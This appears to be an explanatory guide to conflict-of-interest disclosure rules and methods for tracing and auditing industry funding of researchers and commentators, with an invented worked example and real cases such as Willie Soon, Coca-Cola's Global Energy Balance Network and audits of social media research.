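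People who comment on a proposed US federal regulation generally don't have to disclose who funded them, and many agencies accept anonymous comments. Agencies can still ask about funding. When the US workplace safety regulator proposed limits on silica dust in 2013, it invited commenters to disclose who had paid for the research they submitted, but it did not reject comments that left this out.

The EU has a stricter rule for the scientific panel that helps to enforce its AI Act. Article 68 requires the experts to be independent of "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", as quoted in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) by ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group. Each expert must also publish a declaration of interests, but declaring a disqualifying tie doesn't make someone eligible. ICCL argued that the European Commission should exclude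 candidates with conflicts of interest, because companies could challenge decisions based on a panel that was not impartial. It cited a pharmaceutical case from March 2024 in which such a challenge had succeeded. The quoted wording refers to providers, so it is less clear how it applies to an expert funded by an investor in AI companies.

### Registers, filings and paid posts

Organisations that try to influence EU policy join the Transparency Register if they want to meet commissioners or senior officials. Companies declare what they spend on lobbying, while think tanks and other non-commercial groups declare their budgets and largest contributors. The register does not cover individuals acting purely in a personal capacity, so a professor who writes to a commissioner on their own behalf need not register.

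In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires lobbying firms and organisations to file quarterly reports naming the client and the issues. The Act does not count articles or speeches meant for the public, or testimony to a congressional committee, as lobbying contacts. A company could therefore pay a professor to write op-eds all year without making the professor a lobbyist under the Act.

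The organisation is responsible for election and tax filings, so an individual who receives its money breaks no filing rule by not disclosing it. Form 990, the annual tax return that non-profits must publish, leaves out most donors' names but lists larger grants to other organisations and the highest-paid contractors.

The Federal Trade Commission's Endorsement Guides require a clear disclosure in social media posts when an advertiser has paid for an endorsement and the audience would not expect the payment. Their definition of a product can include a company or an industry, so praise for American AI might be covered. But the commission has limited powers over non-profits, and it regulates commerce rather than political argument. Election law requires disclaimers on some paid advertisements, mainly those by political committees or about candidates, but a video about beating China need not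 mention a candidate. It is therefore unsettled whether the two influencers had to name Build American AI, and nobody should report the omission as a breach.

| Venue or record | What someone must disclose | Who enforces it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journals | Relationships over 36 months, and all support for the article | Editors | Ties the author leaves out |
| General science journals | Relevant interests over three to five years | Editors | Older ties, and some comment pieces |
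| NeurIPS | Support and outside income over 36 months, of any amount | Conference organisers | Ties that reviewers might have wanted to know |
| ACM conferences | Support that might seem to influence the work | Organisers and ACM | Has no clear look-back for company money |
| Preprints on arXiv | Nothing | Nobody | All ties |
| Op-eds | Whatever the newspaper requires | The newspaper | Anything the editor doesn't ask about |
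| Testimony to the House | Federal and foreign-government money, and fiduciary roles | The committee | Most fees from American companies |
| Testimony to the Senate | Depends on the committee | The committee | Often all private fees |
| Comments to US regulators | Usually nothing | Nobody | Who paid for the comment |
| EU scientific panel on AI | All relevant interests, with independence from AI providers as a condition | European Commission | Possibly ties to investors |
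| EU Transparency Register | Lobbying costs or main funders | The register's secretariat | Individuals acting alone |
| US lobbying reports | Clients, issues and spending | Congressional officials and federal prosecutors | Op-eds, speeches and testimony |
| US election filings | Donors and vendors of political committees | Federal Election Commission | Subcontractors, and donors to a 501(c)(4) |
| Non-profit tax returns | Finances, larger grants and top contractors | Internal Revenue Service | Most donors' names |
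| Paid social media posts | Payment for endorsing a product | Federal Trade Commission | Much political advocacy |
| Open Payments | Payments by drug and device companies | US health department | Every other industry |

Universities know about many ties that are not in this table, but an essayist published by the International Science Council knew of no university that publishes all its contracts, grants and gifts.

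### The philosophers' letter

Philosophers have almost no disclosure norms, although AI companies now employ them and fund their research. In summer 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, began collecting signatures for an open letter asking all philosophy journals to require disclosure. O'Connor also co-wrote both studies of technology research cited above. Their *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* explains that private money used to be scarce in the field and that philosophers like to think outside forces don't affect them. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes O'Connor as telling *Science* that ties to industry had grown a great deal in five years.

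Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* quotes at length from a letter under which authors would have to declare consultancies, grants and investments that reasonably appear to relate to their research. They would also declare non-financial ties, including free access to a company's data or models and close personal relationships with its employees. The letter proposes a standard checklist, and calls on journals to publish the answers with each paper and add disclosures to past papers. It had more than 200 signatures by July, according to a Chinese news report by 许 (2026), *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系*.

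Some humanities journals already have such a rule. *Preparing your materials*, Cambridge University Press' instructions for one of these journals, requires authors to declare competing interests or state that they have none. The editors of *The Journal of Philosophy* replied under O'Connor and Callender's post that they would consider the letter before reopening submissions.

The most detailed objections came from Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties who had signed it himself. He worried about the paperwork. The US National Science Foundation now asks for a separate form entry for each affiliation, and Lin said it would probably be impossible to work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips. O'Connor answered that inconvenience was no reason to leave industry influence hidden. A time limit would address much of Lin's worry, since most of the journals and conferences above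 ask for only three to five years of disclosures.

Whether travel money had to be disclosed was harder to settle. O'Connor said that typical policies cover it and that professors in California have to report it. Lin, who also teaches there, disagreed. He understood the rules to exempt most professors whose trip is not part of a research grant, and added that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel in its policy. Springer and NeurIPS do, so O'Connor was right that such rules exist, but wrong if she meant that every leading journal has one. Callender recalled that drug companies had once flown doctors to the Bahamas and Paris. He would be suspicious of AI ethics conferences if they were all lavish, in Hawaii and closed to anyone who had advocated regulation. An ordinary workshop that pays for a train ticket is very different, and Callender accepted that fields have to keep adjusting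 what they ask people to disclose as the benefits and drawbacks change.

Lin's third objection was that the argument for disclosing money also seems to support disclosing religion, politics and even voting records, since these can bias an author too. Lin pointed out that *Science* asks authors to disclose personal beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication, and Springer does too. O'Connor replied that company funding differs from ordinary commitments because companies often fund research to protect a dangerous product, and so push the research systematically in one direction. Lin thought churches and political parties sometimes do the same. Better reasons for treating money separately may be that readers can verify a payment but not a belief and that, as Lin noted, a published list of academics' politics could be used against them.

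Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, accepted the core proposal but opposed some of its details. He argued that including friendships with company employees made the disclosures too broad, and that disclosures for old papers would apply a norm that did not exist when the authors wrote them. He thought a failure to disclose might deserve a correction but not a retraction. His larger complaint was that philosophers who write about AI are mostly hostile to it, and that careers and foundation grants reward this hostility. He named his own funders, including the John Templeton Foundation, at the end of the essay. Callender replied that a small number of industry-funded authors had done great damage in the debates over tobacco and climate change, even though most research pointed the other way.

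Several people also wanted to know what would follow disclosure. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, didn't mind a declaration at the end of an article but would object if journals refused to review the work. Callender said that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though he thought cutting ties could be justified in special cases such as tobacco. Another commenter asked how the rule would treat researchers who have signed non-disclosure agreements with companies, and neither organiser answered. Journals will need an answer, because those researchers can't comply with both the agreement and the disclosure rule.

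If a philosophy journal has no rule on disclosing funding, an article in it that omits a company grant has usually done nothing against the rules. An investigator can still report the grant and note that the journal did not require disclosure.

### One fee in four places

Suppose Margaret Tindall, the invented law professor who opposes compulsory safety audits, earned $40,000 advising an AI company and finished the work in March 2023. She starts an article on audits in January 2026 and submits it in September. Over the next two months she opposes the same bill in an op-ed, in testimony to Congress and on social media, each time without mentioning the fee.

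If she sends the article to a journal that follows Springer's policy, she has broken its rule, because the consultancy ended 34 months before she began the work. She would have been within the rules at NeurIPS, which counts back 36 months from submission, because by September the consultancy had been over for 42 months. Under the periods that Bak-Coleman and colleagues give, also counted from submission, she would have had to declare the fee at *PNAS* or *Science* but not at *Nature*. An honest author could easily get this wrong, and an investigator who doesn't know when she started writing can't be sure whether she broke Springer's rule.

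Whether she broke a rule with the op-ed depends on what the newspaper asked her. If the editor asked about paid work in the past five years and she answered "none", she broke the newspaper's rule, and the false answer is evidence of concealment. If the editor asked only about current clients, or never asked, the tie is undisclosed but she broke no rule.

The House form would not have required her to disclose the fee either, because the money came from an American company and she no longer advises it. If she were still an adviser, she would arguably have to declare the role as a fiduciary one, but not how much she earned. Before a Senate committee, what she had to disclose would depend on that committee's rules. A member of either chamber could ask who had paid her, and a knowingly false answer could be a crime.

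Her post breaks no rule as long as nobody paid for it and it only argues against the bill. Her past fee for advice does not make such a post an advertisement. If she were still on the payroll and used the post to recommend the company's audit software, she would have to disclose the connection under the Endorsement Guides.

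## Tracing the funding of one author or organisation

Most of the records that could reveal a tie are free, and an investigator can check the first few in an afternoon. Others take months or cost thousands of dollars, so it makes sense to follow the order of the table, which starts with the quick, free ones. The last column shows how long after a payment or the start of a role an outsider can usually find it.

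| Record | What it can show | What it leaves out | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text and the note about its author | Ties that the author or editor mentioned | Everything else | None |
| CVs and old copies of web pages | Posts, boards and some consultancies | Fees, and work the person never listed | Weeks to years |
| Acknowledgements in earlier papers | Grants, data and free computing | Most consulting and shares | One to three years |
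| Companies' lists of award winners | Named grants and fellowships | Consulting, and gifts to departments | Weeks to months |
| Company registers and investor announcements | Founders, directors and some investors | Most owners of private American companies | Days to a year |
| Non-profit tax returns | Grants to other groups, and top salaries | Most donors, and small fees | Up to about two years |
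| Lobbying and election filings | Clients, issues, and donors to super PACs | Op-eds, and donors to a 501(c)(4) | Days to seven months |
| Advertising libraries | Who bought an advertisement, and roughly what it cost | Who funded the buyer | Days |
| Public-records requests | Contracts, e-mails and outside-income forms | Private universities and private e-mail accounts | Weeks to years |
| Court documents | Contracts, letters and sworn testimony | Anyone whom nobody has sued | Years to decades |
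| A direct question | Whatever the person or funder will admit | Whatever they keep back | Days |

Asking the person about their funding usually comes last, because a question about a particular document is fairer and harder to evade than a general one. However, ProPublica's *Reporting Recipe*, a guide for journalists, suggests asking professors for their disclosure forms before filing a formal request for them.

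### A law professor and a think tank

Suppose that Margaret Tindall, the invented law professor, works at a state university. This time she also advises the Wexcombe Institute, an invented think tank. In March 2026 she publishes an op-ed against a state bill that would make AI developers commission safety audits. An investigator starts looking into her funding in December.

The op-ed gives only the author's university post. Her current faculty page lists no outside work, but a 2024 copy in the Internet Archive calls her a senior adviser to Wexcombe. Someone may have removed the line to hide the role, or the university may have dropped it in a redesign. Wexcombe isn't an AI company, so advising it is not in itself a tie to the industry, and the investigator has to find out who funds it.

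In a 2023 article, Tindall thanks Wexcombe for paying a research assistant. An AI company's list of award winners for 2022 includes an "M. Tindall" at her university, but the investigator finds that the award was for chip design and went to Martin Tindall, an engineer.

Britain's company register, Companies House, lists directors and, for most private companies, shareholders. American states publish much less. A private American company that raises money often has to file a short form with the federal securities regulator, but the form names directors and executives, not investors. Tindall appears in none of these records. One of Wexcombe's directors is a partner at a venture capital firm that has announced investments in two AI companies. This is a reason to ask whether the firm funds Wexcombe, but it isn't evidence that it does.

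Wexcombe's tax return for 2025 shows income of $3.1 million. The public copy omits the donors' names, as the IRS, the American tax authority, allows for most non-profits. Tindall's fee is missing too, because the form lists only the five highest-paid contractors who earned more than $100,000. But non-profits list their larger grants to each other, so the investigator searches other groups' returns for Wexcombe's name and finds $1.2 million from Wexcombe Action, a 501(c)(4).

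The trail ends at Wexcombe Action, whose return shows that a single contributor gave it $1.5 million, but not who that was. According to Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, the tax authority used to receive such names and remove them from the public copies, leaving the number of large donors and the size of each gift. Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) explains that since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups have had to report only the amounts. The group must still keep the names in its files in case of an examination, but a leak from the tax authority would probably not identify the donor. If the donor was a private foundation, its own return would list the grant. Companies and individuals publish no such return, although some large companies voluntarily report their gifts to political groups.

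Tax returns also appear late. With the usual extension, a group that follows the calendar year has until mid-November to file for the previous year. Money that reached Wexcombe in January 2026, two months before the op-ed, may not appear in a return until November 2027.

The state's lobbying register shows that Wexcombe Action opposed the audit bill, as did two AI companies under their own names. Election filings show no gift from a super PAC to Wexcombe Action. Meta's advertising library shows that the group spent between $20,000 and $25,000 promoting Tindall's op-ed on Facebook, which it could have done without asking her. Advertising libraries cover only ads bought from the platform, so they would miss a fee paid directly to an influencer. Reporters learned of Build American AI's $5,000 offers only because its agency tried to recruit one of them.

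Because Tindall works for a state university, the investigator can also request her records. Ten weeks after the request, the university releases some e-mails and a form on which she reported $30,000 from Wexcombe for 2025. In one e-mail, Wexcombe's director suggests the op-ed and offers to help place it. Neither the form nor the e-mails mention a company.

A search of court records finds nothing. It was worth trying because hired expert witnesses in American federal cases must usually give the other side their fee and a list of their recent testimony, and some of these disclosures end up in the public file.

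Finally, the investigator writes to everyone involved. Tindall confirms the $30,000 and says she never asked who funds Wexcombe. Wexcombe Action declines to name its donors. One of the two AI companies says it gave nothing, and the other doesn't reply.

The investigator can now report that Tindall did not mention her income from an institute that received $1.2 million from a group lobbying against the bill, and that the group's main donor is unknown. The evidence neither shows nor rules out that an AI company paid her, directly or indirectly.

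### What public universities release

Tindall's university was more helpful than most. ProPublica's *We Asked Public Universities for Their Professors' Conflicts of Interest* requested staff outside-income forms from at least one public university in each of the 50 states. About 20 universities provided them. More than a third of those that refused cited the privacy of personnel records. The University of Florida said the work would take over 5,000 hours, and Clemson University in South Carolina wanted more than $4,000. The University of Massachusetts accepted $1,025, then decided the forms were exempt and returned the cheque.

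The states that did release forms differed in what they included. Illinois publishes them in a searchable database, but they don't show how much anyone earned. The University of Texas collects the amounts but removed them before handing over the forms. ProPublica compared two nutrition professors who sat on the same federal committee and had extensive ties to food companies. The filings of the one who taught in Illinois were public. Purdue University in Indiana refused the request for the other's, so the reporters pieced together that professor's ties from footnotes in journal articles.

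A request about one named person can succeed where a request for everyone's forms fails. New York's ethics commission, for example, refused to release its whole database but offered the forms of named individuals. Private universities don't have to answer such requests. British universities must normally answer within 20 working days, although they may withhold personal data.

Public records requests can also cover an institute inside a public university. The Capitol Forum's *Dozens of Federal Judges Attended Antitrust Seminars Hosted by Big Tech-Funded Group* (2025) used records from George Mason University in Virginia to show that nearly 60 federal judges had attended the group's seminars, in places such as Hawaii and Portugal. The group is housed in the university's law school and received money from large technology companies.

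### Willie Soon's contracts

Willie Soon, a solar physicist at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argued that the sun was a major cause of recent climate change, a view that climate scientists have widely rejected. Harvard is private, but Soon worked for the Smithsonian Institution, a national research body that answers records requests. Greenpeace sent one in December 2009. The most revealing documents became public in February 2015. Climate Investigations Center's *Willie Soon Harvard Smithsonian Documents Reveal Southern Company Scandal* (2015) sorts the 131 pages of proposals, contracts and reports by funder.

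Southern Company, an electricity producer that burned mostly coal, provided $409,754 between 2006 and 2015, according to Inside Climate News' *Documents Reveal Fossil Fuel Fingerprints on Contrarian Climate Research*. ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and a Koch foundation added nearly $800,000 between 2003 and 2012, bringing the total to about $1.2 million. Nature News (2015) reported more than $1.5 million, but it counted all private funding since 2001.

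The Smithsonian's inspector general said that less than half of this money had reached Soon as salary and that the institution had kept most of it for running costs, as quoted in DeSmog's *Harvard-Smithsonian Profited as Much as Willie Soon with Fossil Fuel Funding* (2015). But the centre paid Soon no other salary, so he depended on grants like these for his living.

In his correspondence with the funders, Soon called his papers "deliverables". In his final report on a $60,000 grant from Southern, he listed the papers and talks it had paid for and described the dangers of carbon dioxide as "too speculative for responsible regulatory policy". After a study for which the Koch foundation had paid $65,000, he told the foundation's executives that the findings raised serious questions about limits on emissions. The Smithsonian also agreed to send Southern advance copies of publications for comment,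 which let the company suggest changes but did not give it a veto.

Another clause barred the Smithsonian from identifying Southern in any publication without its written consent. Soon sometimes disclosed his funding from ExxonMobil, the petroleum institute and the Koch foundation, but did not disclose Southern's. Common Dreams (2015) reported that at least 11 of his papers lacked a disclosure and that eight of these may have broken the journals' rules.

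The clause is strong evidence that the company and the Smithsonian agreed to keep Southern's name out of print. It is weaker evidence about Soon's intentions, because Smithsonian officials signed the contract. A spokeswoman told the Daily Caller News Foundation that companies commonly use such clauses to protect their brands, but that agreeing to this one had been a mistake.

Soon declined to be interviewed when the documents came out. In *Statement by Dr. Willie Soon* (2015), he wrote that money had never motivated his papers and that he had never hidden a grant. He said he had followed what he understood to be normal practice in his field and would disclose more if journals asked the same of authors on all sides. Southern said it funded a broad range of research relevant to its business, and later decided not to renew the agreement, according to Inside Climate News' *Utility Giant Cuts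 Ties With Willie Soon*.

The Smithsonian ordered two reviews of its policies, not of Soon's conduct. They led to a rule that staff must disclose all research funding in their publications, whatever the journal requires (Inside Climate News, *Smithsonian Revamps Disclosure Rules After Willie Soon Controversy*). Days after the new policy took effect, Soon received another $65,000, this time through Donors Trust, a fund that passes on money for donors who want to stay anonymous (SEJ, *Smithsonian Gives Nod to More 'Dark Money' Funding for Willie Soon*). Such an intermediary can comply with a disclosure rule by giving its own name, so readers still don't learn who paid.

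### Coca-Cola's Global Energy Balance Network

The Global Energy Balance Network was a group of professors who argued that people worried too much about diet as a cause of obesity and not enough about lack of exercise. In August 2015 Anahad O'Connor of the New York Times looked up who had registered its website and found Coca-Cola, as the reporter explained in New Hampshire Public Radio's *Coca-Cola Funds Scientists Who Downplay Diet's Role In Obesity* (2015). Two universities told the newspaper, under state open-records laws, that the company had given $1.5 million to start the group. (Looking up a website's owner is still free and takes a minute, but most registrations now hide the name.)

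By then the group's website acknowledged Coca-Cola's support but claimed the company had "no input" into its activities. Candice Choi of the Associated Press decided to test this. She could request the e-mails between the group's president, James Hill, and Coca-Cola's executives because Hill taught at a public university, the University of Colorado, according to Colford's *Reporter provides rare view inside Coke*. Choi had the story by November. Other requesters waited longer. Colorado took eight months to release 11,714 pages of another professor's correspondence.

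The e-mails contradicted the website. *Emails reveal Coke's role in anti-obesity group* (Choi, 2015) reported that Coca-Cola had helped choose the group's leaders and had edited its mission statement. Hill had told a Coca-Cola executive by e-mail that he hoped to help the company shed "the image of being a problem in peoples' lives".

In July 2014 Rhona Applebaum, Coca-Cola's chief health and science officer, had sent the professors a proposal for the network. Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues (2018), in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola’s ‘war’ with the public health community*, list what it promised:

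- a multi-year advocacy campaign, run like a political one
- policy papers and private meetings for policymakers
- nominations of the group's scholars to government panels
- workshops for health journalists, so that the media would turn to the group on any obesity story.

The proposal also called for an "honest broker" that the public would trust. Co-author Gary Ruskin runs U.S. Right to Know, the campaign group that obtained the proposal.

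The sums are easy to mix up. Of the $1.5 million, $1 million went to the University of Colorado, which returned it, and $500,000 to the University of South Carolina, which kept it and said there had been no misuse. Separately, Coca-Cola had provided Hill with $550,000 since 2010. According to Fortune (2015), a spokesperson said this covered speaking fees, travel, education and research, so it would be wrong to call it income. The New York Times gave another figure, almost $4 million, for the company's support of two founders' work.

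In an early e-mail, Applebaum told Hill that everyone involved would have to be open about working with industry, and called this "non-negotiable". But U.S. Right to Know's *Coca-Cola Front Group Tried to Obscure Coke’s Funding & Key Role* quotes John Peters, another Colorado professor in the group, as writing that "we don't want to disclose how much they gave". The website named the sponsor, but the amount it gave and its part in running the group were not disclosed.

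Hill said that Coca-Cola had commented on the group's organisational structure, on the understanding it would be "hands off". According to The National Memo, he said the company had registered the website because the members didn't know how. Muhtar Kent, Coca-Cola's chief executive, admitted that there had not been "a sufficient level of transparency" about its involvement. Applebaum retired. Addady (2015) reported in *The Coca Cola-Funded Anti-Obesity Group is Disbanding* that the network had closed by 1 December, less than four months after the first story.

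### Common mistakes

A campaign against Google's influence shows how tracing goes wrong. In July 2017 the Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* listed 329 research papers on public policy that Google had "in some way funded". Academics complained, and three days later the project answered them and corrected several entries in what is now the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*. (The project hadn't disclosed most of its own funders. The one that had come forward was Oracle, which was fighting Google in court.)

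Much of the trouble came from treating a grant to an institution as a grant to a person. The report found 216 papers that did not acknowledge Google's money, but 131 of these were by people whose only link to the money was a job or affiliation at an organisation that Google funded. The project listed one scholar because of her affiliation with a Stanford centre, then removed her papers when the affiliation turned out to be unpaid. It kept those of a Stanford professor whose salary and research money came from the law school's general budget, arguing that a gift to one part of a university frees money for another. That may be true, but it supports saying only that Google funded the professor's centre. Google complained in *Responding to the “Campaign for Accountability” report on academic research* that the report blamed it for work by any organisation it had ever given money to.

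The project also got dates wrong. It counted a 2014 fellowship as funding for a 2011 paper, and included another author's paper published before his fellowship began. The simplest precaution is to record when each tie started and ended, next to the dates when the author wrote and published the text. A company's announcement is a poor guide to the dates of a tie, since it may come months before or after the money.

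Confusing people's names causes similar errors. The project referred to Google's payments to "Schwartz's employer" when answering a complaint about papers by the law professor Jason Schultz. Paul Schwartz is another law professor in the database. Before connecting a record to a person, an investigator should match at least two details besides the name, such as the department and the subject of the grant. This check would have ruled out Martin Tindall's chip award.

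Two authors had disclosed Google's support in papers that the project marked as undisclosed. Some papers have a funding statement in the final version but not in the draft that circulates online, so anyone tracing funding needs to check both.

The opposite mistake is to treat an empty search as proof of independence. The project left out a Google-supported privacy centre at Georgetown University because neither Google nor the centre appeared to have disclosed the support. A law professor who had helped direct the centre then pointed out the omission. When a search finds nothing, the investigator should report which records it covered and on what date. Someone searching Soon's papers in 2014 would probably have found no mention of Southern Company, because its contract kept its name out of them.

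## Auditing the disclosures in a body of publications

In a disclosure audit, the auditor runs the same search on every author in a set of publications and compares the results with what each author declared. Tracing one critic's money can reveal an omission, but it can't show how common omissions are, because people usually investigate someone they already suspect. An audit can estimate this if the auditor chooses the publications before knowing who has ties.

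### The steps, and two ways to read the result

1. Fix the set of texts by a written rule, such as every article in certain journals that mentions a certain subject.
2. Decide which companies and which kinds of tie count, and how far back to look.
3. Collect ties from records other than the declarations, such as payment registers, award lists and CVs.
4. Check the matches by hand, because people share names and databases contain errors.
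5. Compare the ties with the declarations.
6. Estimate what the search missed, by testing it on people whose ties are known from a better source.

The fifth step produces a small table, like this one from *Conflict of interest and risk of bias in systematic reviews on methylphenidate*, which covers 44 reviews of research on a drug for attention-deficit disorder.

| | Tie found online | No tie found | Total |
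|---|---|---|---|
| Authors declared a tie | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Authors declared none | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| No statement | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 21 | 44 |

Eight reviews had an undisclosed tie. That is 35 per cent of the 23 reviews with a tie, which measures how often authors fail to disclose. It is also 30 per cent of the 27 reviews that declared none, which indicates how far readers can trust a statement of "no competing interests". The two percentages are close here but far apart in other audits, so anyone quoting one should say which it is.

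### The 2026 audit of social media research

In January 2026 Bak-Coleman and colleagues published an audit of social media research that had appeared in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four of their sister journals. They searched a free database, OpenAlex, for articles that mentioned social media or a large platform in the title or abstract. They then used overlaps between the articles' reference lists to identify the core of the field, which left 295 papers by 1,210 authors.

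The team counted three kinds of tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, which were funding, employment, and writing a paper with a company's employee. A tie counted if it fell within the journal's look-back period of three to five years. It did not have to concern the platform in the paper, because a study of one company's product can affect its rivals. The team found the ties in OpenAlex and in companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie against a second source.

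| What the team looked for | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie visible anywhere in the article | 20% |
| Any tie, including those found by the search | 49% |

About 145 papers had a tie, and about 59 of them disclosed at least one, which leaves about 86 that disclosed none. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 per cent, or about 95, had a tie. Because 95 is slightly more than 86, a few of these papers must have mentioned a company elsewhere, for instance when thanking it for a grant. Those few disclosed a tie, although their competing-interest statements were incomplete.

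Bak-Coleman and colleagues call every tie within the period "disclosable", but whether a journal's rule covers a past co-author depends on the rule's wording. The gap between 20 and 49 per cent is therefore not a count of broken rules.

A paper counts as tied if at least one author has a tie, so half the papers could be tied even though only 21 per cent of the authors were. To measure how concentrated the ties were, the team added up the years in which each author had received funding from a company or worked with its staff, counting a year with two companies twice. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the total. Almost all authors with six or more papers in the set had a tie.

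Papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as the others in citations, news and policy documents. They were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would suit a company that wanted its users, rather than its platform, blamed for misinformation. But the audit can't show whether the money changed researchers' interests or went to people who already had them.

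The team declared its own ties in some detail. For example, Google and Meta had paid for conference accommodation, and a research centre that two of the four belong to had received money and computing credits from Microsoft. The team did not release its data or code, because these would identify individuals. That is understandable, but outsiders can't check whether a particular paper belongs in the 49 per cent, and an author whom the team counted by mistake can't find out.

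### Why the 14 per cent cannot correct the 49

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also read the CVs of the journals' academic editors, which list grants that no company announced and no paper acknowledged. This let them measure the share of real ties that their main search detected (its sensitivity). In the public data, they found only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor, with a plausible range of 5 to 25 per cent.

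Dividing 49 per cent by 0.14 does not give the true share of papers with ties, because the result is 350 per cent and a share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The main problem is that the 14 per cent describes years of funding and the 49 per cent describes papers. The search needs to find only one tie for one author to count a paper. Suppose that a company funded a professor in each of the five years before a paper appeared, and that the search had a 14 per cent chance of spotting each year. It would then have a 53 per cent chance of spotting at least one of them. If the paper had three such authors, the chance would be 90 per cent. (Real years are not independent, because one grant often covers several of them, so the true chances would be lower. They would still normally be well above 14 per cent.)

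The figure also leaves out collaboration, which was the most common kind of tie and is much easier to find because the joint papers are public. Because a small group of academics received most of the support, many of the missing years probably belong to people the search had already found. Finally, the figure is based on the CVs of a few editors, who may not resemble the authors. About 27 of the 80 editors had a tie of any kind.

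The 14 per cent does suggest that 49 per cent is probably too low, at least under the team's definition of a tie. To estimate by how much, an auditor could draw a random sample from the 150 papers without a known tie and read every author's CV. If 15 papers in a sample of 50 had a tie, that would suggest 45 among all 150 and raise the total from 145 papers to about 190, or 64 per cent. This estimate would still miss most consulting work and shareholdings.

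Even a perfect search for payments would miss some influence. In October 2026 a lawsuit revealed internal documents from Meta. *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they include plans to work with the US National Academies of Sciences on a study of social media and young people's mental health, and to "greatly shape" its questions. O'Connor co-wrote the audit with three others, and the post gives no reply from Meta to these documents.

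### Editors, reviewers and the figure of 80 per cent

Eighty academics had edited 167 of the 295 papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 34 per cent of these editors had a tie, and that they had handled 35 per cent of the papers. None of the published articles mentioned these ties. Of the papers handled by an editor with a tie, 11 per cent were by that editor's recent co-authors, whose work editors are expected to pass to someone else.

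The team describes editors as nearly twice as likely as authors to have a tie, but the comparison is unfair because the team read the editors' CVs but not the authors'. Ties among editors are at least as common in medicine. *Conflicts of interest of editors of medical journals* (Haque, Minhajuddin and colleagues, 2018) found that 320 of 703 physicians who edited influential American journals had received payments from industry.

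Journals rarely name their reviewers. The team found 82 reviewers' names across 49 papers, and 29.9 per cent of these people had a recent tie. Those who did may have told the editor privately.

From all this, the team estimated that 79.9 per cent of the papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer. Readers can redo the calculation from the figures in the article. The team reports that 194 papers had a known tie through an author or editor, which leaves 101. It assumes that each of those had two reviewers, each with a 29.9 per cent chance of a tie. The chance that neither reviewer had one is 0.701 × 0.701, or 49 per cent, so about 51 of the 101 papers would have a reviewer with a tie. Adding the 194 gives 245 papers, or 83 per cent.

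The main text does not explain the difference, but 194 is probably a slip. It is 66 per cent of all 295 papers, but 66 per cent is the share with a tie among only the 167 papers that had an academic editor. For the other 128, the team knew only about the authors' ties, and roughly 49 per cent of those papers had one. That makes about 110 papers with ties in the first group and 63 in the second, or 173 in total. Working backwards from the published 79.9 per cent gives 174. The published range of 74 to 85 per cent also fits 174, whereas 194 would give 78 to 88.

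The next table starts from 174 papers and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the reviewers | Papers with a tie somewhere |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 59% |
| Two each, with a 29.9% chance of a tie | 80% |
| Two each, with a 19.9% chance | 74% |
| Two each, with a 39.9% chance | 85% |
| Three each, with a 29.9% chance | 86% |
| Two each, who either both have a tie or both have none | 71% |

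The team observed ties for about 59 per cent of the papers. The other 21 points depend on 82 reviewers who agreed to let a journal print their names, and who may have more or fewer ties than other reviewers. The last row matters because editors often pick reviewers from the same circle. It would be fair to report that an estimated 80 per cent of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. "Industry influenced 80 per cent of the research" would be wrong, since a paper counts even if its only tie is a reviewer who once wrote a paper with someone at Microsoft.

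### Earlier audits in medicine and nutrition

Early audits only counted declarations. Sheldon Krimsky and L. S. Rothenberg did this in the 2001 study that found few journals had a disclosure policy. Declarations were rare even in journals that had one, but it's impossible to tell from a count whether the authors had no ties or had ties they didn't declare.

Auditors have used the Open Payments register to check declarations. *Discrepancies in self-reported financial conflicts of interest disclosures by physicians* (Taheri, Kirubarajan and colleagues, 2021) combines their studies in a meta-analysis. The results of the individual studies vary a great deal.

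An analysis reported by MedTech Dive examined the relevant articles of the 100 doctors whom ten device makers had paid most. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress, a conference on scientific publishing, covered three articles by each of 121 highly cited authors. Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues checked speakers and poster authors at a conference of orthopaedic surgeons (*Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting*, 2022). *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* is about research on drugs for inflammatory bowel disease, and *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* is about research on a surgical implant.

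| Audit | Result |
|---|---|
| Best-paid device doctors | Declared a conflict in 84 of 225 relevant articles (37%) |
| Highly cited authors | 40 of 363 articles matched the register fully (11%) |
| Orthopaedic conference | 482 of 1,380 people had an inconsistency (35%) |
| Bowel disease drugs | 89 of 116 authors with relevant payments disclosed them all (77%) |
| Pelvic mesh | 28 of 149 authors paid over $100 declared a conflict (19%) |

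The audits used different criteria, though doctors who study bowel disease may also be more honest than surgeons. The bowel disease audit counted only payments relevant to the article. The audit of highly cited authors required a complete match, so an author who declared four companies but omitted a fifth failed.

The payment threshold also affects an audit's results. In the pelvic mesh audit, 121 of the 149 paid authors had declared no conflict or made no statement. For 54 of them, payments totaled between $100 and $1,000 over three years, which might be a few dinners. Raising the threshold to $1,000 would cut the number of apparent nondisclosures by nearly half.

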